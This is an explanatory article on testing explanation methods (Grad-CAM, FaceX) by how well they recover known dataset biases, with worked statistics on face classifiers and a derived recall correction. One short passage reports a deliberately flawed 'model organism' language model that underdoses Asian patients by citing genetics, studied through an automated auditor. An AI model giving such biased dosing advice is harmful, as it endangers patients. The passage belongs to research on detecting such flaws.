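# Recall of known dataset biases as a test of explanation methods

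## Explanation methods and the problem of checking them

Explanation methods are procedures for identifying what a trained machine-learning model depends on when it produces an output. Researchers have published hundreds of them but have trouble telling which ones are good, because what a model truly depends on is usually unknown. One way to test them is to use datasets with known biases, in which a label is correlated with an attribute that should be irrelevant to it. A tester trains a model on such a dataset, runs the explanation method on the model, and counts how many of the known biases appear in the explanation.

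Most of the models in question are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and scores each of a fixed set of classes; the class with the highest score is its prediction. A training program adjusts the model's weights on thousands of labelled examples until the predictions agree with the labels, so nobody writes the classification rules by hand. A modern network has millions of these weights. Anyone can measure how often the finished classifier is right, but inspecting the weights reveals almost nothing about why.

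*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* (MIT News) illustrates the need for explanations with a network that detects cancer in mammograms, which may perform well while relying on a watermark or timestamp that happens to accompany the tumours.

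A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as why a model called a particular scan cancerous, while a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. Most of the methods that Nauta and colleagues found in the literature from 2014 to 2020 are local. Local explanations are awkward for finding biases, since a bias is a regularity over many inputs. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) object that a user of single-image explanations must inspect a great many pictures and form a general impression, which is neither objective nor repeatable. Their method, *FaceX*, summarises heatmaps over the regions of the face.

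### The main kinds of explanation

An attribution method gives each part of an input an importance score. For images the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture, also known as a saliency map. A much-used example is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers turn an image into a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the last of these layers, where the patterns are fairly high-level (parts of objects, for instance) and the grids still preserve rough positions. For a class *c* with score *y*, it computes how much the score would change with a small change in each cell of feature map *A*, and averages over the *Z* cells to get one weight for each map *k*:

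$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the maps in proportion to their weights and sets negative values to zero, which is all that the function ReLU does:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result, enlarged to the size of the picture, is a coarse heatmap of the regions that raise the score for *c*. It shows where these regions are but doesn't identify the attribute, so a bright patch over the mouth could mean lipstick, a smile or a moustache.

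Counterfactual images, which are versions of an input with one thing changed, come closer to identifying the attribute a model relied on. If the score for "woman" drops when an editing program removes the lipstick from a portrait and changes nothing else, the model relied on the lipstick in that portrait. Some methods instead search for the smallest edit that changes the prediction.

Training-example attribution ranks the training examples by their influence on a prediction, and the user has to work out what the most influential ones have in common. A text generator can also produce descriptions in words, either together with the prediction or afterwards. These can name an attribute directly, which a heatmap cannot, but a fluent description may still be false.

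### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that convincing heatmaps can be misleading. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and computed heatmaps at each stage. A heatmap that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal as the weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed. With Integrated Gradients, another popular method, the structure of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

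Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute part of this verdict. They argue that the tasks introduced a confounder, so some of the failures may be due to the tasks rather than the methods. This calls for caution in deciding which methods should fail, but it does not justify judging explanations by eye. Yona and Greenfeld call evaluation beyond visual inspection a fundamental challenge.

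Viewers can just as easily reject a true explanation. A heatmap that covers the background instead of the object looks wrong, but Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) note in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* that it may accurately show a bias the model has learned. One well-known classifier, for example, told wolves from huskies by the snow. In *Unifying VXAI*, a survey of ways to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) set out the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed explanation, and a viewer who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion in only one of them.

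Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge takes it for the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are useful but unfaithful. Its heatmaps don't reflect the classifier's reasoning, since they highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users still soon perform better with the heatmaps than without them, because a sensible-looking map accompanies a correct answer.

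Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could judge whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They reject human-made answer keys on similar grounds, since these express what people think the model should do. They also want faithfulness measured by degree, since every explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. In practice, evaluation has been less strict. Nauta and colleagues found that, of the papers they reviewed that introduced a method, one in three offered only hand-picked examples as evidence.

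Explanations of language models are no easier to check. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive natural-language explanations can hide a model's use of spurious correlations, and describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

There are many automatic measures for checking explanations, but their results conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of their measures apply to explanations that pick out a few words as important. Sufficiency measures how much the model's score falls when only those words are kept, and a small fall is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when those words are deleted, and a large fall is better.

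Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about which explanation is better. Suppose a classifier gives the review "very dull, awful" a score of 0.9 for "negative". It gives 0.6 to either adjective alone or to both without "very", 0.5 to "very" alone, and 0.9 to "very" with either adjective. One explanation picks "dull" and another picks "very". Keeping only the chosen word lowers the score by 0.3 for "dull" and 0.4 for "very", so "dull" does better on sufficiency. Deleting "dull" leaves the score unchanged, because "awful" has the same effect, while deleting "very" lowers it by 0.3, so "very" does better on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct because the measures test different properties, and a tester who wants a single verdict must first decide which property matters.

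### Known biases as an answer key

A dataset bias here means an association in the training data between a label and some other attribute. Selvaraju and colleagues found one in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each class from an image search engine. Men appeared in 78 percent of the doctor pictures and women in 93 percent of the nurse pictures. The model did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82 percent accurate at test time, and it misclassified several women doctors as nurses. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the class sizes the same, and retrained the model. The new model reached 90 percent accuracy on a more balanced test set.

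For text, *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes "model organisms", language models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. One of them has a race bias in medical answers. When asked about the right loading dose of a drug for a 35-year-old Asian man, it chose the answer with the lowest dosages and cited genetic differences in metabolism.

A model trained on data with such a bias may not learn it, but the bias can look like a ready answer key for testing explanations. A tester can establish it without examining the model, since the 93 percent comes from counting pictures. Training also favours whatever reduces error, and gender alone would sort 85.5 percent of those doctor and nurse pictures correctly (the average of 78 and 93), so one would expect the model to learn the bias and a decent explanation to reveal it.

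The resulting yardstick has three steps:

1. List the biases in the training data.
2. Train a model on the data and apply the explanation method to it.
3. Count how many of the listed biases the explanation reports.

Two quantities describe the outcome. Let *K* be the set of known biases, *E* the set of biases that the explanation reports, and *R* the set of attributes on which the model does rely, meaning that its output changes when the attribute changes and all else stays the same. Then

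$$\text{recall} = \frac{|K \cap E|}{|K|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|E|}.$$

Suppose a tester knows of five biases in a set of portraits with gender labels: lipstick, earrings, blond hair, hats and glasses. The explanation lists lipstick, earrings, blond hair and a dark background. It includes three of the five known biases, so recall is 60 percent. Suppose also that experiments confirm that the model relies on lipstick, earrings and blond hair but find no reliance on the dark background. Three of the four listed items are then correct, so precision is 75 percent.

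Recall takes little work to measure because it requires only the list of known biases, while precision takes more because it requires evidence about the model. Using the list to measure precision too would wrongly penalize an explanation for finding something the model does rely on but nobody had thought to list.

Counting also requires a rule for partial answers. In *How to train your model organism*, an automated auditor investigating the drug-dose model made only a generic complaint about dangerous departures from standard care. When it also had a readout from inside the model, it identified underdosing. To capture such differences, the study uses a language model to grade each answer from 1 to 5 against a written statement of the true bias.

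Recall alone is easy to game, because a method that reported "gender" for every model would have scored perfectly on the doctors and nurses example. More generally, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it. According to *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), attribution methods give different results on the same language model, so at least some of them must have their own biases towards certain words or positions. A method biased towards the first word of a sentence would report a first-word bias in any model, even one that had none.

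One remedy is to vary the bias while keeping the explanation method fixed. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) used models trained on data of varying composition. Its criterion was that an accurate method should report no bias for an unbiased model and steadily more as the bias grows.

### Where the yardstick belongs among other tests

Dembinsky and colleagues gathered 362 papers that propose automatic ways to evaluate explanations, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Some tests use only the explanation, for example by measuring its length. Others change the input and record the prediction, or change the model, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Tests in the largest group, with 119 references, compare explanations with a ground truth that comes with the dataset. Those in the next largest, with 75, change the features that the explanation ranks as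 important.

DFKI, the German research centre behind the survey, keeps an online catalogue of these groups. Its entry on ground-truth comparison distinguishes two sources of truth. In a synthetic dataset, the designers control how features produce labels, ideally so that only one rationale works, and the comparison tests faithfulness, which the catalogue calls fidelity. When human annotators mark what they consider relevant, the comparison tests plausibility. According to the entry, both comparisons assume that "accurate model predictions imply alignment with the intended rationale", meaning that a model that predicts correctly does so for the reason given in the ground truth.

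Planted biases can come close to satisfying this. MIT News describes work in which MIT researchers first weakened every association between the original images and their labels, then added a conspicuous new feature, such as a rectangle whose colour depends on the class. A model that still predicts with high confidence must be relying on the added feature.

Documented biases have the advantage of resting on counts rather than annotators' opinions, but they are a harder case because a model can also use other features of the dataset to reach the right label. Any model that got more than 85.5 percent of the doctor and nurse pictures right must have used something besides gender, perhaps white coats or stethoscopes, and its accuracy doesn't show whether it used gender too. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) finds the same weakness in several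 synthetic tests for tabular data, whose designers define the ground truth independently of the model and so risk missing how it actually behaves.

DFKI's entry repeats a recommendation to score only examples that the model classifies correctly and with enough confidence, so that a poor model does not lower a good explanation's score. This is sensible for objects in photographs, but for biases it discards some of the best evidence, because a model's reliance on gender shows in the women doctors it labels as nurses. Jacovi and Goldberg also insist that an explanation should account for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

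## A worked case: the FaceX tests on face classifiers

Sarridis and colleagues released FaceX in December 2024, and their tests of it cover every step in measuring recall of known biases. They planted biases in some training sets and left others unaltered. They also trained a model with a debiasing method to see whether the explanation would change.

The classifiers in these tests predict gender or age from a portrait. Most were trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels each, such as "smiling", "blond hair" and "wearing lipstick". The researchers tested them mainly on CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 CelebA portraits with outlines of 19 regions, and kept these portraits out of the training data.

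### From heatmaps to ranks

FaceX starts from a Grad-CAM heatmap for each test portrait and combines the heatmaps into one importance value per region. It takes the average heat over the pixels of a region and then averages over portraits. For region *r*,

$$I_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P_{i,r}|}\sum_{p \in P_{i,r}} H_i(p)$$

where *H* is the heat at pixel *p* of portrait *i*, *P* is the set of pixels that the region covers in that portrait, and *N* is the number of portraits in the average.

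Suppose there are two portraits. The upper lip covers 400 pixels in the first and 500 in the second, with a total heat of 280 and 250. Its average heat per pixel is 0.7 and 0.5, so its importance is the mean of the two, 0.6. The skin covers 20,000 pixels in each portrait, with a total heat of 4,000 and 6,000, so its averages are 0.2 and 0.3 and its importance is 0.25. The lip ranks higher although the skin has almost twenty times as much total heat. Without dividing by area, large regions would nearly always rank highest.

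The region with the highest importance gets rank 1 and the one with the lowest gets rank 19. A lipstick bias counts as recovered well if at least one lip ranks near the top.

The regions include more than parts of the face. *Image explanations*, a sample report from the fairness toolkit MAI-BIAS, which includes FaceX, has entries for 16 of them: skin, hair, nose, mouth, neck, necklace, clothing, background, and two each of lips, ears, eyes and eyebrows. The others are eyeglasses, earrings and hats. For each region, FaceX also displays the small patches of the test portraits that had the most impact, which helps a user identify the attribute responsible for the heat. The rank doesn't take the patches into account, so it measures only whether FaceX found the right place.

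A coarse heatmap can't easily separate nineteen regions. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, applied Grad-CAM to classifiers trained on CelebA. The last layer of their network reduced a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covered a block 32 pixels wide. The upper and lower lips can easily share a block, and enlarging the map to the size of the image spreads the heat further, so the values for neighbouring regions tend to rise and fall together.

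### One planted attribute

The FaceX researchers planted each bias by selecting a subset of CelebA in which an attribute matched the label 99 percent of the time. In the lipstick case, 99 percent of the women wore lipstick and 99 percent of the men did not. They did this for six attributes, once with gender as the label and once with age. They then trained a classifier on each of the 12 subsets and ran FaceX on test portraits balanced for both the label and the attribute.

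The FaceX researchers expected the models to take these shortcuts because they thought an attribute such as lipstick was easier to learn than gender. Their score makes the stronger assumption that a biased model will consistently prioritize the biased region over all others. They concede that there is "no guarantee that the model will exclusively focus on this region", but make the assumption because they lack solid ground truth and want a quantitative test rather than visual inspection alone.

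The table below gives the 12 ranks. Its last column shows how hard each attribute is to recognize, measured by the average of a separate CelebA classifier's two error rates (missing the attribute and wrongly reporting it).

| Planted attribute | Rank, gender model | Rank, age model | Error of the classifier by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 6 | 3 | 1% |
| Lipstick | 1 | 1 | 5% |
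| Blond hair | 3 | 2 | 6% |
| Smiling | 1 | 1 | 6% |
| Earrings | 5 | 1 | 11% |
| Necklace | 2 | 1 | 19% |

The mean rank is 2.25, compared with an expected 10 for a random order. Turning the ranks into a recall score requires a cut-off, and the score depends heavily on which one is used. FaceX recovers six of the 12 biases if only first place counts, ten if the top three count, and all 12 if the top six count.

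FaceX clearly missed two biases in the gender models, eyeglasses and earrings. For eyeglasses, it ranked the eyes, eyebrows and nose highest. The researchers write that FaceX struggles to capture this bias, and suggest that the model looked at areas next to or behind the glasses, possibly because the subset had only 3,114 portraits with glasses. The age subset had 5,322, and glasses ranked third there. For earrings, FaceX highlighted the lips. Women who wear earrings often wear lipstick too, so the model may have learned to use lipstick instead because it was easier.

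If that is what happened, FaceX explained the earrings model correctly and scored lower for it. The same score could also come from a wrong explanation. For example, one model might rely on earrings, but the heatmap blurs them into the neck and hair. Another might ignore earrings and rely on lipstick, and the heatmap shows this correctly. FaceX could rank earrings fifth for both, although only the second explanation is right. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence from outside the ranking, such as counterfactual portraits in which only the earrings change.

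Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers to predict the attributes themselves, so a classifier for earrings would be expected to use the ears. They then measured what share of the Grad-CAM heat fell inside the area where they expected it. With ordinary training, the share was 70 percent for portraits that the classifier labelled as showing earrings, and 71 percent for eyeglasses. Grad-CAM can evidently highlight the ears when a model uses them, which is some indirect evidence that the method was not the only reason for the earrings in fifth place.

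In that study, the expected area for eyeglasses was a group of large blocks around the eyes, which was also used for narrow eyes and bags under the eyes. A heatmap centred on the eyes would pass that test but could count as a miss in FaceX, which has separate regions for eyes, eyebrows and glasses. The sixth place may therefore be due to how finely FaceX divides the face more than to what the model or Grad-CAM did.

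Averaging over all portraits can also hide an attribute, because a FaceX average mixes the heatmaps of portraits with and without it. For portraits that the ordinary classifier labelled as having no earrings, only 13 percent of the heat was in the expected area. In a version trained with more weight on the rarer class, the share was 40 percent. Zhang and colleagues point out that the absence of earrings can show in other places, including those that indicate the person's gender.

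The choice of heatmap technique also matters. For the attribute "attractive", whose expected area is the whole head, Zhang and colleagues found 95 percent of the heat inside the area with Grad-CAM and 6 percent with its variant Grad-CAM++, on the same classifier. So FaceX's ranks are a test of Grad-CAM and the averaging together, and a different heatmap technique could produce a different order for the same model.

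The error rates cast doubt on the expectation that the planted attributes are easier to learn than the labels. The classifier in the table, which gave more weight to rarer classes, mistook 1.7 percent of the men for women and 0.8 percent of the women for men, so gender was easier than any planted attribute except eyeglasses. Age was much harder, with an error of 14 percent for the label "young". A shortcut is therefore less useful for recognizing gender than for judging age. FaceX's ranks fit this pattern, averaging 3.0 for the gender models and 1.5 for the age models.

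This is modest support for the view that some of the misses were due to the models. A high error may reflect inconsistent labels rather than a difficult attribute, and some of the gender classifier's accuracy may come from lipstick. Ease of learning also does not explain the order within each column. Eyeglasses were the easiest attribute to recognize but ranked last for both gender and age, while necklaces were the hardest but ranked second for gender and first for age.

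A 99 percent correlation can also leave a model relying mainly on what it was supposed to learn. In an earlier paper, *FLAC*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a different colour assigned to each digit. When 99 percent of the training digits had their assigned colour, the network still read 90.8 percent of the test digits correctly, even though colour did not help identify them. It had mostly learned the shapes. At 99.9 percent, its accuracy fell to 11.8 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. Faces are harder than digits, so these figures do not carry over directly.

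### Two planted attributes

In a second set of 12 tests, the FaceX researchers planted two attributes at once, each 99 percent correlated with gender or age. They recorded the rank of whichever biased region came first and the rank of the other.

| Planted pair | Ranks, gender model | Ranks, age model |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair and smiling | 1 and 11 | 1 and 10 |
| Earrings and smiling | 1 and 11 | 1 and 6 |
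| Eyeglasses and hat | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| Earrings and necklace | 4 and 7 | 1 and 2 |
| Lipstick and necklace | 1 and 2 | 1 and 11 |
| Smiling and necklace | 1 and 12 | 1 and 2 |

The better-placed region has a mean rank of 1.25 and the other 6.67. In a random order the figures would be about 6.7 and 13.3. Taking the better of two ranks favors the method, so the 1.25 is not clearly an improvement on the 2.25 from the single-attribute tests. If a top-three rank counts as recovery, FaceX recovered 15 of the 24 planted attributes, or 63 percent, compared with 83 percent when only one was planted. Both regions were in the top three in only four of the 12 tests.

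The researchers attribute this to how deep networks learn. If one attribute is enough for accurate predictions, the model relies on it and makes little use of the other. They expect a model to use both only when both are hard to learn, and otherwise to use the easier one.

Some of the results favour this explanation. In the gender model, the mouth ranked first when smiling was the only planted attribute, and the necklace ranked second when necklaces were. When the researchers planted both, one of these regions fell to twelfth. FaceX had ranked each region highly in the single tests, so it probably didn't drop because FaceX was unable to find it. The results for earrings and necklaces planted together also lend some support. These were the two hardest attributes in the single tests, and in the age model they ranked first and second, as the researchers would expect. In the gender model they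 ranked only fourth and seventh, perhaps because gender is easy enough to learn without either.

However, the method itself could produce the same drop. Suppose that a model relies mostly on the smile and somewhat on the necklace. The heat around the mouth spreads to the lips, nose, skin and neck, and each of these may rank above the necklace. The model's second most important attribute could then rank far lower only because the strongest one has many neighbours. The ranks are compatible with both explanations. They also don't show which attribute of a pair came first, so a reader cannot check whether it was the easier one.

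The researchers planted one more bias, between gender and race, by selecting portraits from FairFace, a set of 108,000 balanced for both, so that the correlation was again 99 percent. They tested on Racial Faces in the Wild, which has 40,000 portraits with equal numbers from each racial group. These portraits have no outlined regions, so another model had to predict them. FaceX highlighted the skin, and the patches with the most impact showed mainly dark skin. The highlighted skin alone would have been poor evidence of racial bias, since any face classifier might use the skin to judge features such as stubble or make-up, so most of the evidence in this test comes from the patches.

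### The unaltered datasets

The test closest to the basic yardstick uses CelebA unmodified. The researchers identified the five attributes that most often accompany the gender label in the training data and used the regions where these appear (lips, necklace, earrings, skin and hair) as the answer key. They then trained one gender classifier on CelebA and another on FairFace, which they did not expect to have the same biases, and applied FaceX to both using the CelebAMask-HQ portraits.

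| Region in the answer key | CelebA model | FairFace model | CelebA model with that bias planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lips | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Necklace | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Earrings | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Skin | 7 | 7 | not tested |
| Hair | 18 | 16 | 3 |

Rank 1 is the strongest here too. The original table's caption is confusing because it associates "higher" values with a model that reproduces the biases, but "higher" must mean closer to rank 1.

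The researchers note that four of the five regions are in the top seven for the CelebA model and conclude that FaceX effectively identified four of the five biases. By the same count, the FairFace model scores three out of five, even though it was chosen for not having these biases. This makes the 80 percent recall for the CelebA model less impressive.

The researchers do not compare the counts with chance, but the comparison takes only a little arithmetic. If the order of the 19 regions were random, the top seven places would contain 7 × 5/19 = 1.84 of the five listed regions on average. The probability of finding at least four there is

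$$\frac{\binom{5}{4}\binom{14}{3}+\binom{5}{5}\binom{14}{2}}{\binom{19}{7}}=\frac{1911}{50388}\approx 4\%$$

and the probability of finding at least three is about 24 percent. The CelebA result would thus be rather unlikely by luck, and the FairFace result would not be surprising at all.

These percentages are approximate, and they probably make the CelebA result look better than it is. The lips are two regions, and in the single-attribute tests the researchers accepted a high rank for either one. If the same rule applies here, the probabilities rise to about 6 and 32 percent. The calculation also treats the regions as independent, but heat on one part of the face spreads to adjacent parts.

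The cut-off at seventh place is also somewhat suspect, because the fourth region appears exactly there. If only the top three places counted, the CelebA model would have two of the five regions and the FairFace model none. If the top 13 counted, each model would have four. The mean rank, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is 7.0 for the CelebA model and 9.2 for the FairFace model, compared with 10 for a random order. The difference between the models is therefore in the expected direction but small.

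Nearly all of that difference comes from the lips, which rank first in one model and thirteenth in the other. The necklace's rank differs by three places, and the skin's rank is the same in both models. Earrings and hair rank slightly higher in the FairFace model, where they should rank lower. One plausible reason is that FairFace is balanced for gender and race but not for jewellery. The researchers observed high values for earrings, necklaces and eyeglasses in the FairFace model and interpreted them as possible biases in that dataset. If they are right, the FairFace model is a weak control, because it may have some of the biases it was supposed to lack.

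FaceX already ranked the lips first in the ordinary CelebA model (last column of the table), and they stayed first after a lipstick bias was planted. The earrings and the necklace each moved up by one place in their planted tests. The high ranks of these regions are therefore weak evidence that FaceX detected the planted biases, since it ranked them about the same without those biases. This comparison is rough, because the planted tests used smaller training sets and a balanced selection of test portraits, and ordinary CelebA already links lipstick and jewellery with women. Hair, by contrast, rose from eighteenth to third when blond hair became a nearly perfect sign of gender, which is the clearest evidence in the gender tests that FaceX responds to a change in the data.

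The same jump helps explain why FaceX missed one bias in unaltered CelebA, where it ranked hair eighteenth. Hair reached third place in the planted gender test and second in the age test, so averaging over its large area doesn't always keep it from ranking highly. The ordinary CelebA model probably makes little use of hair, even though hair is among the attributes that most often accompany the gender label. If so, the eighteenth place is correct, and the list of known biases used to score FaceX is wrong about this model.

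### Before and after debiasing

In the last test, the FaceX researchers changed only the model. They trained one gender classifier on portraits in which blond hair accompanied the female label 99 percent of the time, then trained another with FLAC, their group's debiasing method.

FLAC works on the network's internal representation of each picture, a list of numbers from which the last layer makes the prediction. In a biased gender classifier, a blond man may be represented much like a blond woman. FLAC uses a second network, whose representations capture the unwanted attribute (here the hair colour), and proceeds in three steps:

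1. It uses the second network to judge which pairs of portraits share the attribute.
2. It selects the pairs in which the label and the attribute disagree, such as a blond and a dark-haired woman, or a blond woman and a blond man.
3. It adds a penalty to the training loss that pulls together pairs with the same gender and pushes apart pairs with different genders.

The total loss is the usual one plus the weighted penalty, $L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{FLAC}}$. Sarridis and colleagues define the penalty so that it pushes the main network to represent two pictures as similar to the extent that the second network represents them as different. The method needs at least a few exceptions to the bias, such as blond men, and the remaining 1 percent supplies them.

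Before FLAC, hair and eyebrows were among the regions with the highest values. After it, the heat on them was much lower. This is better evidence than a high rank in a single model, because the bias varied and the explanation method did not. The eyebrows may have changed along with the hair because the two usually have similar colours, but spillover from the hair could have had the same effect.

The test depends on FLAC having worked, but the evidence for that comes from a different task. Sarridis and colleagues trained networks on CelebA to predict blond hair, with gender as the unwanted attribute. On portraits that contradicted the bias, accuracy was 59.0 percent with ordinary training and 88.7 percent with FLAC. The FaceX test swaps the two attributes, and its results include heatmaps but no such accuracies. One would expect the heat on the hair to fall if the new model relied less on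 hair, but nothing in the test measures that reliance separately.

Sarridis and colleagues state that FLAC does not account for several sources of bias at once, which affects how to read the second heatmap. A model that has stopped using hair colour may still use lipstick. The FaceX researchers acknowledge that the debiased model could have other, unknown biases, but they do not search for them.

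MAI-BIAS has since used FaceX as an inspection tool, to help users notice when a classifier relies too much on accessories. There is no list of known biases in this setting, so there is no recall score. *BiasX*, by Mape, Lucero and Sy, describes a similar tool that overlays Grad-CAM++ heatmaps on facial landmarks. It compares how often each facial feature is highlighted in misclassified women and in misclassified men, and averages the differences into a single bias score, but it does not rank the regions.

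The FaceX tests report one rank per case, with no spread over repeated training runs. In the BiasX experiments, Mape and colleagues trained their baseline network ten times on balanced data, and the bias score ranged from 0.085 to 0.162. Their score is not a rank, so the size of the variation does not transfer to FaceX. But if retraining alone can nearly double such a score, a difference between fifth and sixth place in a single run means very little.

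## What follows from a high or low recall score

FaceX ranked hair eighteenth for the ordinary CelebA model, probably because the model made little use of hair. A recall score counts this as a failure of FaceX. The score is supposed to measure the explanation method, but it also depends on the data, the model and the scoring rule. An explanation has genuinely recovered a known bias only if four things are true:

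1. The bias is in the data from which the model learned.
2. The model relies on it.
3. The explanation reports it.
4. The scorer recognises the report as a match.

The explanation method is responsible only for step 3. The score records only the outcome of step 4, so a bias can count as recovered even if an earlier step failed.

### Where the chain can break

Step 1 fails when the list of biases doesn't match the data the model was trained on. A tester may count attributes over a whole collection but train on a subset, or may trust attribute labels that are often wrong. The list can also be too short if the network was pretrained on other data, because it then already has associations that no count of the new dataset will show.

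Step 2 fails when the model reaches the right labels in another way. Researchers have studied this problem closely for graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls it incorrect to judge an explanation by a ground truth that the model does not rely on. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises a list of such pitfalls by Faber and colleagues. In one of them, two classes each have their own pattern of nodes, but the model outputs "class 0" by default and "class 1" only when it detects the second pattern, so it never uses the first. A gender classifier could similarly detect signs of a woman and label every other portrait as a man. An explanation that reported no male attributes would then be correct but would receive a lower recall score.

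At step 3, a method can miss a bias that the model uses, but it can also report one without any evidence from the model. Faber and colleagues warn that a trivial rule, such as choosing the nearest nodes, may match the answer key. A text generator told only that a classifier separates doctors from nurses could guess "gender" from common stereotypes.

The scoring in step 4 depends on cut-offs and wording. A scorer may accept a heatmap that highlights the mouth as evidence of a lipstick bias when the model was using the smile, or reject "cosmetics" because the list of known biases has "lipstick". Hits and misses therefore have several possible causes.

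| A hit may mean that | A miss may mean that |
|---|---|
| the method detected the model's reliance | the method overlooked the model's reliance |
| the method repeated an association in the data that the model does not use | the model does not use the bias, so the method was right to leave it out |
| the method guessed, or highlights anything conspicuous | the model uses a related attribute, which the method reported instead |
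| the scorer accepted a report about something else | the scorer rejected a correct report |

### A formula for expected recall

A simple formula shows how much these causes can distort a score. The formula and the correction that follows from it are derived here using only elementary probability, not taken from published work.

Let *q* be the share of the known biases on which the model relies. Let *s* be the probability that the method reports a known bias that the model uses, and *f* the probability that it reports one that the model does not use. If the scorer makes no mistakes, then

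$$\mathbb{E}[\text{recall}] = qs + (1-q)f.$$

Suppose there are ten known biases and the model relies on six, so *q* = 0.6. A faithful method that reports each bias in use with probability *s* = 0.9 and each of the others with probability *f* = 0.05 will report on average 5.4 of the six biases in use and 0.2 of the other four. Its expected recall is 0.56. Another method ignores the model and repeats the associations in the data, reporting each known bias with probability 0.9 whether or not the model uses it. Its expected recall is 0.90, so the worse method scores much higher.

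A perfect method, with *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, would score exactly *q*. Any method that scores above *q* must have reported at least one bias that the model does not use. In the example, a recall of 70 percent would prove a false report, but only to someone who knew that *q* was 0.6.

The score alone does not determine the values of *q*, *s* and *f*. A recall of 0.56 could also come from a mediocre method (*s* = 0.56) tested on a model that uses every bias on the list. The score also gives developers poor incentives. Raising *s* by 0.1 adds 0.1*q* to the expected score, while raising *f* by 0.1 adds 0.1(1 − *q*). When the model uses fewer than half of the listed biases, a developer can therefore raise the expected score more by making the method report unused biases than by improving its detection of used ones.

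This problem disappears as *q* approaches 1, which is why testers plant biases so strong that the model can hardly avoid them. Testers can also measure *q* with experiments on the model, but they then lose the main convenience of recall, which is that it needs only a list of known biases.

### Subtracting the score on a control model

A control model makes it possible to compare methods without knowing *q*. Suppose the control uses none of the known biases. Everything on the list that the method reports for it is then a false report, and the expected recall is *f*. Subtracting this from the score on the biased model gives

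$$qs + (1-q)f - f = q(s-f).$$

The table applies this to the two methods from the example and to a third, which reports few biases but never a false one.

| Method | *s* | *f* | Recall, biased model | Recall, control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Repeats the data | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

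Since *q* multiplies every method's difference by the same amount, ranking methods by their differences also ranks them by *s* − *f*, even if *q* is unknown, as long as it is above zero. This holds only for methods tested on the same pair of models with the same list. If another model used 30 percent of the biases instead of 60, the faithful method's difference would be half as large, about 0.26, even though the method had not changed. Ranking by *s* − *f* also treats a missed bias and a false report as equally bad, which may not suit every user.

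A partly debiased model can serve as the control. If it still relies on a smaller share *q*₀ of the biases, the difference becomes (*q* − *q*₀)(*s* − *f*), which ranks the methods in the same order but with smaller gaps between them. Random variation between training runs may then hide those gaps.

The derivation assumes that *f* is the same for both models. If the control's value is *f*₀ instead, the difference is *q*(*s* − *f*) + (*f* − *f*₀), where *f* − *f*₀ is an error. Heatmaps could well violate the assumption. When a biased model relies on lipstick, heat may spread from the lips and produce false reports for nearby regions. This would not happen in a control that ignores lipstick, so *f* would exceed *f*₀ and the method would look better than it is. The error matters most when *q* is small, because a small *q* shrinks *q*(*s* − *f*) but not the error.

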